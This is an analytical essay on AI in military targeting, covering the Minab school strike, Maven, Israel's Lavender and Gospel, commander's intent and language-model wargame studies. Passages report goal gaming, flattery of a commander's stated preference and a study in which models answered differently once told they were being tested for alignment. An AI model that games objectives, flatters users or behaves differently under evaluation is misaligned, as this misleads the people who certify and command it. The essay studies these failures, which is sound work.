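American doctrine also includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, called target vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to The Decoder, nobody has established whether CENTCOM vetted its targets.

According to Amnesty International (2026), strikes across Iran began at 9.45 am local time, and the provincial governor said that the school was struck at 10.45. Planners had chosen the target beforehand, and it was a building, so it could not move. The schedule for opening the war induced the shortage of time, which makes it harder to argue that a further check was not feasible under the duty to verify targets.

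Counts of the dead at the Minab school differ. The Minab prosecutor's final figure is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them children, and Iranian officials said in March that at least 175 people had died. The two lower counts are probably more accurate than the higher totals that circulated first, because they nearly agree and the prosecutor's is broken down by category.

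### Did people or software cause the mistake?

Many critics at first blamed AI, especially Anthropic's Claude, which was then running inside Maven. Albergotti's sources instead blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. They said the military at that time used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and took known fixed sites from the lists. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the school.

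Seven months later, according to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's own inquiry had found that the strike rested on flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI.

Both accounts can be true. People created the record and failed to correct it, but officers may still have trusted software too much if they assumed that somebody had recently checked the target because it appeared in a modern system. A record from 2013 looks as clear on the screen as one from yesterday. It is unclear from Bloomberg's summary whether this happened, because "overreliance on AI" could refer to several kinds of software and several steps of the targeting cycle.

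Maven's reported role in the campaign makes this explanation plausible. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a speech in which Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the munitions. Choosing a unit and a munition takes the target's identity as given, so if the record lists a school as a naval facility, the software can produce a well-designed plan to strike the school.

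Later reporting has weakened one part of Albergotti's account. He wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. If CNN's sources are right, the commanders above those reviewers had reason to doubt it because they had seen warnings about the age of the intelligence.

Albergotti also argues that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. An internet search could have prevented the attack, and Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings. But software finds such a listing only if someone has connected it to public sources and set it to check the target list against them. A model that receives only the official database will repeat the database's errors.

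### How many people does the checking take?

The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each, the work takes

1,000 × 0.5 hours = 500 hours.

To finish 500 hours of target review within 24 hours, a force needs about 21 reviewers working without a break. With eight-hour shifts, it needs 63, or 125 if two people must check each target.

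The pace slowed later. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, about 460 a day, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). To reach the official total of 13,000 in 38 days, they would have needed to hit about 290 a day after that. At that rate, 18 reviewers on eight-hour shifts could have given each target half an hour of review.

These are small numbers for the US military, but the reviewers need training. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had become a dying career field during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

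A half-hour review might not have saved the school if the reviewer had spent it rereading the same entry. If a proper check, with fresh images and a search of public sources, takes four hours, a thousand targets need 4,000 hours, or 500 eight-hour shifts. A small team could not do that on the first day of a war, but the United States chose when to attack and already had a target list. Seventeen people working every day could have checked them all in the 30 days before the war.

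CENTCOM had lost many of the people who might have helped. Congress had required the Pentagon to set up an office for reducing civilian harm, and Hegseth cut it by about 90 per cent soon after he became defence secretary, according to NPR (2026). Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that CENTCOM's ten-person team shrank to one, and that the command restored only a handful of posts for the operations in Iran. Over the same 30 days, ten people could have spent nearly two and a half hours on each of 1,000 targets, compared with about 14 minutes for one person.

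A former Pentagon official told the Daily Herald that the strike was a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. ProPublica reports that another critic, Wes Bryant, was a senior adviser in the civilian-protection programme until the cuts forced him out, so he knows the work well but has a stake in the argument. The cuts made a check less likely, but a larger team might have spent its time on other targets, or the same commanders who bypassed the warnings might have overruled its advice.

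Some targets, such as a launcher that leaves a tunnel, appear only during the fighting, so nobody can check them beforehand. A force that checks its fixed targets before the war can assign more reviewers to these urgent cases once the fighting starts.

### The unpublished inquiry

According to Cohen, the Pentagon completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and they gave strong evidence that the United States had struck the school. President Trump still blamed Iran in March, but by June he said instead that "Mistakes are made," Crust News recounts.

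The Pentagon gave the main investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who submitted findings in April, but CENTCOM held on to them. In May, CENTCOM's head said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). A US official later attributed the delay to the need to further examine failures that went back years and involved many layers.

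By early July, analysts had not begun the usual third stage of a damage assessment, a review of all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. One official told CNN that the special investigation replaced this stage, but another source said the two could have run at the same time. CENTCOM also restricted access to its interviews with service members involved in the strike. Cohen's sources thought this information could have helped commanders who were still attacking targets in Iran avoid similar mistakes.

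In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the investigation, according to the Associated Press's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. It described the school as "clearly identifiable" and judged that leaving the old entry in the database was worse than negligence. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible.

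In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the Pentagon's report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. A month after the elections, the Pentagon had apparently still not published it. Until it does, outsiders cannot examine the evidence for overreliance on AI or learn which warnings the commanders saw.

### Maven's accuracy in the field

According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they are weak evidence about the models US forces use now.

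If 40 per cent of detections are wrong, review is clearly worthwhile. A reviewer who catches half the errors and overrules 2 per cent of the correct detections would reduce the error rate to about 21 per cent. In bad weather, when more than 70 per cent were wrong, even rejecting detections at random would have helped. But an analyst looking at the same blurred picture will also do worse than usual, and the 84 per cent figure does not cover those conditions.

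The figures measure how well a model recognises objects in images, but the mistake at Minab involved an old database entry for the school. Even a perfect image model could have labelled the school simply as "building", and the commander would still have needed to know who was inside.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In Gaza, reviewers reportedly did little to check the systems' output. Israel's military has used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. A second system, Lavender, marks people as suspected members of armed groups, according to intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 and Local Call in 2024. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war.

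The 20-second checks that the officers described were mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had earlier reviewed a sample of several hundred names and found an error rate of about 10 per cent. It then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence each time.

Reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. Working eight hours a day, 100 analysts could finish the longer review in about 23 days. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

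Lavender's likely errors had little to do with whether a target was male. The reported errors included a man with the same name as a militant and a man using a phone that a militant once owned, and a check of the target's sex would miss both. The check could catch a case in which a woman was using the phone, but it would catch almost no other errors, so the list would be about as inaccurate after review as before.

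Sampling the list was a sensible way to measure its error rate, but it could not show which of the other names were wrong. The army reportedly still used the result to justify checking less.

The Israeli military denies this account. It says that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since software that cross-references records can also rank people. The dispute about the 20 seconds is factual, and no independent body has published an audit of the approvals that could settle it. Both accounts could be accurate if people ignored the rules, since the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they and their colleagues did.

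### Early use in Syria and Somalia

In a 2019 case from Syria, a correct detection led to a wrongful attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, describes the case, drawing on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven. US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

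A man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were in the vehicle on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and the commander mistakenly treated it as a threat. Barisha would count as a success if Maven were scored on recognising vehicles. But if Maven had missed the vehicle too, the three men would probably have driven home. Better detection can therefore increase harm to civilians if it shows soldiers more people and vehicles without telling them which are hostile.

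Shabibi also examined Somalia. Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle airbase, where US special forces operated. Its developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the project's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced and found no evidence that AI had reduced it.

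Comparing the periods before and after Maven arrived cannot show that it caused the rise in civilian deaths. Earlier in 2017, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and US forces then attacked more often. If 30 strikes killed six civilians one year and 60 killed 12 the next, deaths would double even though the average number killed per strike stayed the same. Looser rules could also make each strike more dangerous to civilians, even if the software had no effect.

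The US military also still keeps secret which strikes Maven's algorithms assisted. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. The Pentagon may have the records for this comparison, but outsiders do not. According to Airwars, the US military did not publicly link Maven to particular strikes until February 2024, when CENTCOM's technology chief said Maven's algorithms had helped identify some of more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

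Shabibi's finding still weakens the claim that Maven made American strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced the danger of each strike, civilian harm might have been expected to fall, or at least to rise more slowly than the number of strikes. Supporters could answer that the looser rules hid an improvement, but they would need the same secret records to prove it.

### What did human approval add?

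Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said he was confident that a human was in the loop during military strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. A human probably was in the loop at Minab. On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed the erosion of meaningful human control among its concerns. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that day that witnesses had told Congress human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

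The wartime cases support the witnesses, but approval failed in different ways.

| Case | Reported or likely error | What people could check | Effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | A database entry was years out of date | Newer images, public listings and warnings about old data | Let the error through |
| Gaza, from 2023, as the officers described it | Lavender linked the wrong person to an armed group | Mostly whether the target was a man | Left the list almost unchanged |
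| Barisha, 2019, on Barakat's account | The commander took a civilian vehicle for a threat | A moving vehicle during a raid | Turned a correct detection into an attack |
| Somalia, from December 2017 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, because the records are secret |

Journalists and investigators look into attacks that went wrong, so these cases cannot show how often approval fails. If an officer at CENTCOM refused a nomination because the building was a clinic, there was no attack to investigate. The Pentagon has not published how many nominations its reviewers refused during the 38 days, or how many of those refusals were correct.

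The failures also call for different remedies. At Minab, commanders reportedly had a warning and could have postponed the strike. A rule blocking approval of outdated entries until someone rechecked them would have forced the commanders to act on that warning or openly override it. In Gaza, the reviewers needed more time and access to the intelligence behind each name. The commander at Barisha had less time to wait because soldiers were nearby, but could perhaps have had an aircraft follow the vehicle to see whether it drove towards them.

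## Can a system follow a commander's intent?

Reviewers would have fewer mistakes to catch if the software planned from the start for what the commander is trying to achieve. Armies already tell human subordinates this in a short statement called the commander's intent, which gives an operation's purpose and its desired end state (the conditions that should exist when it is over). Subordinates act on this statement when the plan no longer fits. Several researchers now want to give machines the commander's intent as well.

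### Intent in mission command

Under the US Army doctrine in *Mission Command* (Department of the Army, 2019), commanders write their intent themselves and keep it to about a paragraph. They deliver it face to face if they can, so that subordinates can clear up doubts at once. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The intent has to explain the wider purpose behind the mission, because subordinates use it to decide what to do when something unexpected happens. It also sets limits on what they can decide for themselves.

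Armies call this way of leading mission command. The commander decides what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. It grew out of the Prussian army's reforms after Napoleon defeated it at Jena, when reformers realised that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The Army's example comes from April 1864, when Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and left the plan to him. Sherman replied six days later that he would also keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Grant had not asked for this in the instructions the Army quotes, but Sherman had understood why all the Union armies were to attack together.

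The right amount of freedom for subordinates depends on the task. The Army, for example, controls a river crossing more tightly than a pursuit because many units have to act together in a short time. Even during a crossing, it expects subordinates to use their initiative when their orders stop making sense.

Suppose a commander gives a battalion the order "stop the enemy crossing the river, keep the bridge usable". By the Army's standard this is a poor statement of intent, because it gives two tasks and no purpose. An experienced engineer officer can make up for that. They would ask who needs the bridge and when, and learn that a friendly brigade has to cross it in 48 hours. They also learned the same doctrine as the commander, have trained with this headquarters, and may have seen the brigade's fuel trucks on the road that morning. They can object that one battalion is not enough, or refuse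 if the order is clearly unlawful.

Armies check that subordinates have understood the commander's intent. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), a team largely from the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two routines for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the intent in their own words. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission, including the risks and the resources they need. The team blames the lack of face-to-face briefings for confusion at Nasiriyah in 2003, when an American A-10 aircraft attacked a unit of US Marines. A commander who doubts a subordinate's plan can also ask for the analysis behind it, which is harder with software whose workings nobody can follow.

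### The bridge becomes a number

Planning software that searches for the best plan needs something to measure. Suppose the staff turn the order into a cost for each plan:

*J* = *E* + 2*L* + 10*D*

Here *E* is the number of enemy vehicles expected to cross, *L* is the expected number of casualties in the battalion, and *D* is the percentage of the bridge's load capacity that the plan would destroy. The software looks for the plan with the lowest *J*.

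| Plan | *E* | *L* | *D* | Cost (*J*) | Time until the brigade can cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the near bank with infantry and artillery | 6 | 12 | 1 | 40 | 6 hours |
| Mine and crater the roads to the bridge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 days |
| Blow up the bridge | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | Weeks |

The software rejects blowing up the bridge and ranks mining the roads first. This plan satisfies the order as written, because it stops nearly all the enemy vehicles and leaves the bridge undamaged. But engineers would need five days to clear the mines and fill the craters, and the brigade has to cross within two. The staff's measure, damage to the bridge, didn't capture the commander's aim of getting a brigade over it.

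The formula did not include the table's last column. Once somebody notices this, the staff can easily fix it by adding a rule that a military column must be able to cross within 48 hours. This rules out the mining plan, and the software may then find a better option than the staff's plan to hold the bank. For example, anti-vehicle mines that destroy themselves after 24 hours might let three vehicles across and result in two casualties, for a *J* of 7, and the road would reopen in time.

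The hard part is noticing the problem. A commander who reads "mine the roads" in a one-page plan will probably see it, but it is easier to miss in a plan of 200 separate orders, on a screen that shows a cost of 4 and no damage to the bridge.

A language model that takes the order as prose input might do better than the formula, because its training data include many accounts of armies holding bridges for their own use. Its output might even include the engineer's question. But if the model then passes numbers to a separate optimiser, it has to convert the order into numbers, as the staff did, possibly in a step that nobody reads.

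### Ways of encoding intent

The simplest way to convey a commander's intent to a system is a fixed rule, such as "no mines within 500 metres of the bridge". Engineers can test whether software obeys the rule, and investigators can check afterwards whether it did. However, a rule covers only what the people who wrote it foresaw, and it stays in force after the reason for it has gone.

Weights, like the 2 and the 10 in the formula, let the software trade one aim against another. They also express moral judgements that are easy to overlook. The formula treats one casualty in the battalion as exactly as bad as two enemy vehicles getting across, and few commanders would endorse that if they saw it in words. Because the aims can be traded, the software would recommend blowing up the bridge if there were enough enemy vehicles on the far bank, whereas a fixed rule would still forbid it.

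Kate Devitt's 2023 chapter *Meaningful Human Command* proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents patients use to state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would work through an operation in simulation beforehand with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones. The directive would record the authorised missions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, the legal limits, and who is responsible for what. Devitt proposed it for autonomous systems that are out of contact, but staff could prepare planning software in the same way. A rehearsal would expose the mined roads if the simulation continued after the enemy gave up, through to the brigade's crossing.

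Devitt sees two limits to the analogy. A directive carries little authority if the person who signed it was poorly informed, so a commander must know what the system can and cannot do. There is also much evidence from medicine that advance directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and few conversations are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that machines, unlike people, can be restricted to a few functions that planners can think through, and cannot change their minds about what they agreed to. This gives some assurance that a machine will obey, but it does not help the machine respond when the facts change, whereas a patient's relative can at least conclude that the patient would not have wanted this treatment in these circumstances.

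Machine-readable mission models address part of this problem by recording how tasks relate to purposes. The 2026 chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, by Adam Hepworth and colleagues, points to Onto4MAT, an ontology (a formal vocabulary of things and their relations) for teams of people and machines. In the river example, such a model could record that the battalion protects the bridge because the brigade will cross it on Friday at 06:00. Planning software could infer that mines on the road defeat this purpose even though they leave the bridge intact, but only if someone had entered the link between the road and the brigade.

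Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional robot ambulance. Its commander tells it to put concealment before speed and to send a message with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent, the message fails to get through, and the ambulance takes the detour anyway. The commander later approves. They present this as disciplined initiative, meaning independent action within the commander's intent, and most people would want an ambulance to behave this way. But if a machine may relax its limits whenever it loses contact, an enemy can loosen them by jamming the radio. Commanders would therefore need to specify which limits a system may relax and which always apply.

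In 2020, Robert Bunker rated commander's intent as only partly applicable to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change this rating to yes, though they agree with Bunker that machines cannot take part in mutual trust. They rely heavily on the ambulance story, but they chose its ending, so it shows what they hope for and is not evidence that a machine can follow a commander's intent. They also admit that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

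The most ambitious proposal would build the commander's intent into every part of the software before an operation starts. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, published in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University describe a system's behaviour as a mixture of slow and fast components, *A*(*f*), where *f* is frequency. The commander's intent and policy limits change slowly, while reactions to enemy movements change fast. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), determines how strongly each component affects what the system does. In the river example, the weighting would preserve the aim of getting the brigade across and adjust how freely the software could move guns from hour to hour.

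This is a useful description of what should stay stable, but Annett and Giordano do not explain how to derive *W*(*f*) from a commander's paragraph and report no experiment. Speed of change is also a poor guide to importance. If headquarters cancels the brigade's crossing, the most stable part of the intent changes in a minute, and the software must treat that change differently from a brief false alarm on the far bank.

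### How a system drifts from intent

The plan to mine the roads is an example of gaming a goal, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A system can do this without malice or confusion. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. If the objective is wrong, better optimisation makes the problem worse, because a stronger search finds more loopholes.

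Correcting the objective does not help when a system has learned a different goal that gave the same results in training. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. A planning model could fail similarly if it were trained only on exercises in which no friendly unit needed the road afterwards. It might learn to block roads, do well in every such test, and then recommend laying mines in front of the brigade.

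People may also misread what such a system has learned. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply robot that keeps close to the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its reward function gives extra weight to familiar data. The soldiers think it has grown attached to the sergeant, which would lead them to expect loyalty in situations where the robot will do something else.

Language models add the risk of flattery. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier research which found that models adjust their answers to what users seem to believe, and that their explanations can omit the cue that influenced the answer. A commander who types "I like the mining plan, any problems?" may get a weaker warning than one who asks for a comparison of all three plans, because the system has followed the commander's stated preference at the expense of the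 commander's intent.

Human staffs flatter too, which is why the Department of the Army tells commanders to welcome ideas that contradict the views of higher-ranking people. With software, a commander can guard against flattery in a way that is awkward with colleagues, by asking for the analysis before revealing a preference, then starting a new session and asking for the case against the plan. If the two answers differ on facts, such as how long the mines take to clear, an engineer can check them.

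### Language models in simulated wars

Language models already help staffs develop plans in Maven, so it matters what they propose when a commander has not spelled out every limit. Researchers have mostly tested this by putting models in charge of countries in invented crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models they tested escalated at the start of a crisis, and that most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models in 2025.

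*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, by Toby Drinkall of the University of Oxford, applied the method to targeting. Drinkall ran 90 simulations of an air war, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation one model played six fictional nations for 14 turns, and each nation could choose three actions per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces.

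| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Only Llama and Gemini differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes. The harm also grew as the simulations went on. Drinkall estimated the civilian deaths expected from striking each civilian or dual-use target, based on three past attacks on that type of target. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

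These strikes were a small share of the models' actions. Six nations took three actions in each of 14 turns, or 252 in total, and choosing at random from the menu would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Even Llama avoided civilian targets most of the time. But an assistant that listed a hospital or a refugee camp as a target once in every 73 actions would still need a careful reviewer. Drinkall warns that the menu may have encouraged violence because half its actions were strikes, and all three models are now old. The rise in harm may partly reflect a worsening war, but it is still a reason to check an assistant's later suggestions as closely as its first ones.

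Newer models also showed worrying patterns when they led opposing states through simulated nuclear crises in Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that threats in these simulations were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side give way. Under pressure, the models reduced their violence but never conceded or withdrew. A commander who needs the battalion intact next week may do best to give up the riverbank, but a planning assistant with this tendency might never list that option.

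Models also differ in style. An earlier study by Payne and Alloui-Cros covered nearly 32,000 decisions in a repeated game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile ones, which badly hurt their own results. Payne saw striking parallels in the later crisis games. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, it may therefore have changed the kinds of plans and errors that officers see, which is one reason to test again after every change of model.

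Two studies raise further doubts about whether a system can follow a commander's intent. Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Shrivastava and colleagues found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions. If planning software proposes mining the roads in six runs out of ten, a commander who sees one run cannot tell whether the plan follows from the intent or from chance.

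Chupilkin tested how much one added sentence changes a model's willingness to start a war, using 20 recent models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a national leader and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt described five features of the war as either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times, then did so again with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start, which gave 12,800 ratings across all the models.

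The sentence cut average willingness from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models became more reluctant. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview changed the most, falling from 26.83 to 0.06. The probability of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, but adding it made civilian victims the most influential factor for 12.

Once the models were told about the test, they mostly gave less weight to reasons for going to war. After adjusting for the narrower range of scores, Chupilkin found that the effect of civilian victims rose only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.88 standard deviations, while the effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79 and that of domestic support from 0.60 to 0.30.

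Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence can reasonably be read as an instruction to apply human values, and a system that follows intent should respond to instructions. But the result is a problem for certification, because an army that tells a model it is being tested may measure one set of priorities and then use the model with another. A phrase in a template, which no commander chose, could also change how software weighs a brigade's crossing against the battalion's casualties. The experiment used one blunt sentence and a very simple scenario, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a real headquarters.

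None of these experiments gave a model a commander's intent and then changed the situation. The closest work that Drinkall reviews is COA-GPT (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), which tested how quickly language models produced military plans, how well the plans fitted the strategy, and how the models responded to a commander's input. A more direct test would give officers and models the same intent and order, then report an event that makes the order obsolete. Experienced commanders could judge the new plans without knowing whether an officer or a model wrote each one.

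### Setting intent early or approving late

Annett and Giordano argue that final approval comes too late to give people real control. By then, software may have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving few options. The river example supports their argument. A commander who first sees the plans when they all rest on the wrong measure can either accept a bad one or lose hours starting again. Stating the purpose at the outset would have improved every plan. Involving people early also leaves time for an engineer or a lawyer to object, as does Santoro's control by design.

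The main objection is that intent changes with events. Suppose that on the second day headquarters sends the brigade to a different crossing 20 kilometres upstream. It may now be best to blow up the bridge, but a rule that protects it is still in force. Devitt quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke's warning that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force.

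An encoded intent can go out of date within days. Suppose it depends on five assumptions, such as the brigade's route and the level of the river, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding each day. If they fail independently, the chance that all five still hold is about 77 per cent after one day (0.95⁵) and 46 per cent after three (0.95¹⁵).

This objection is stronger against rules and weights than against a stated purpose. Mission command works because purposes usually outlast plans. If a mission model records that the bridge matters because the brigade will cross it, cancelling the crossing removes the reason to protect the bridge. But purposes change too. If the government opens ceasefire talks, the commander may no longer want a battle at the river, and the software cannot get that information from sensors on the riverbank.

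A decision support system does not have to rely on intent set in advance alone, as an autonomous weapon that is out of contact may have to, because a person must act on its recommendations. Commanders can therefore set their intent early, so that it shapes the many small choices inside a plan, and then check what has changed when they approve the plan. To do this, they need to see the plan's assumptions and when somebody last checked them. The encoded intent could also expire after a fixed time unless the commander renews it. An earlier review could be triggered by the commander's critical information requirements, a list of facts that staff must report at once.

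The back brief needs some adapting for a language model, which can restate an intent fluently without using it in the plan. A commander can test whether the model used the intent by changing one fact and asking for the plan again. If the model is told that the brigade will no longer cross and still protects the bridge, the crossing probably had no influence on the original plan. Staff should repeat the test several times, since the plan may also change by chance.

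## How can a system be corrected and improved after it is fielded?

A commander who notices that planning software has ignored the brigade's crossing can reject the plan. But the software will keep making the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it unless somebody changes it. The officers who find such faults usually depend on engineers to fix them, and those engineers are often far away and work for another organisation.

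### Control across the lifecycle

Many researchers now argue that human control over military AI consists of decisions people make throughout a system's lifecycle, not just the decision to approve an attack. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) examines human control in this way. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) builds on that paper with practical advice developed with 49 specialists.

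The main argument is that early decisions limit later ones. If developers train an image model only on video from spring, it may fail at harvest time however carefully an analyst uses it. If designers leave near misses off the screen, the commander cannot consider them. For the software in the valley, the decisions look roughly like this:

| Stage | Who mainly decides | What they can still change |
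|---|---|---|
| Whether to build | Political and military leaders | Everything, including whether software should nominate buildings at all |
| Data | Developers and intelligence staff | The places, seasons and sensors that the training examples cover |
| Design | Engineers, ideally with future users | What the screen shows, and how easily a user can ask for more evidence |
| Purchase | Procurement officials | The supplier, and the right to test the software, see its logs and delay updates |
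| Testing | Testers, lawyers and operators | The permitted uses, and whether to release the system |
| Training | Instructors and unit commanders | How well users know the system's typical faults |
| Use | Commanders and operators | The area, the minimum score, the pace of work and the response to each recommendation |
| Review | Commanders, analysts and developers | The data, model and procedures for the next version |
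| Retirement | Military leaders and procurement officials | Whether to stop using the system, and which parts to reuse |

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* summarises a three-part series in the journal International Law Studies that applies this argument to weapons. It covers designers, commanders and operators, and concludes that operators have in some ways the least control, because they may have to follow a very fast system for hours through an interface that can hide the system's uncertainty. This is less true of decision support, where an analyst with an hour and a telephone can learn things about the shed that no designer could have known. Control over the whole lifecycle therefore depends on getting what analysts learn to the people with the most power to change the software, who know the least about the village.

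One objection is that the lifecycle account makes control too easy to claim. Someone decided to buy each system an army owns, so a ministry could call all of them human-controlled. If dozens of people each control a small part, each can also blame the others. The account is therefore useful only if an investigator can find out who made each decision, what they knew and what they could have changed. Control at earlier stages also doesn't replace the final check, because the law still requires those who decide on an attack to verify the target.

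Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, try to make control testable. They work at Britain's defence research laboratory and draw on a NATO research group, whose report NATO released on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). They ask six questions about the user:

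- Can the user choose freely among the possible courses of action?
- Can the user change what the system does?
- Does the user have time to decide and step in?
- Does the user understand the situation?
- Does the user understand the state of the system and the basis for its output?
- Can the user predict how the system will behave?

The NATO group turned these questions into draft requirements with bracketed blanks. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. Each project has to fill in the blanks with something measurable, such as ten minutes for each nominated building, and then watch trained users to see whether that is enough. This improves on asking for "meaningful" control, though the right number is hard to choose.

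### One correction from start to finish

Suppose a patrol reaches the shed in the valley before any attack and finds a grain dryer. The analyst who nominated the shed now has to record the software version, the score of 0.91, the video and radio data behind it, what the analyst thought at the time and what the patrol found. If the analyst records only "wrong target", engineers may not be able to reproduce the error. The AutoPractices Project compares such detailed records to the black boxes in civilian aircraft.

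The engineers run the same data through the same version of the software. The image model correctly identified the building as resembling a storage site, but the next step wrongly treated trucks at night as a sign of rockets. The engineers then look at 100 previously nominated sites that soldiers later inspected. Of the 40 nominated during harvest weeks, 16 were barns, compared with 6 of the 60 from the rest of the year. They conclude that the software mistakes harvest traffic for military traffic.

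They can fix this by changing the procedure, the training data or the model. Changing the procedure is quickest. Starting tonight, analysts must ask someone who knows the village about the harvest before they pass on a nomination that depends on truck traffic. Adding labelled video of harvest traffic to the training data takes weeks. Changing the model so that night traffic counts for less may be faster than adding the video, but it affects nominations all year round.

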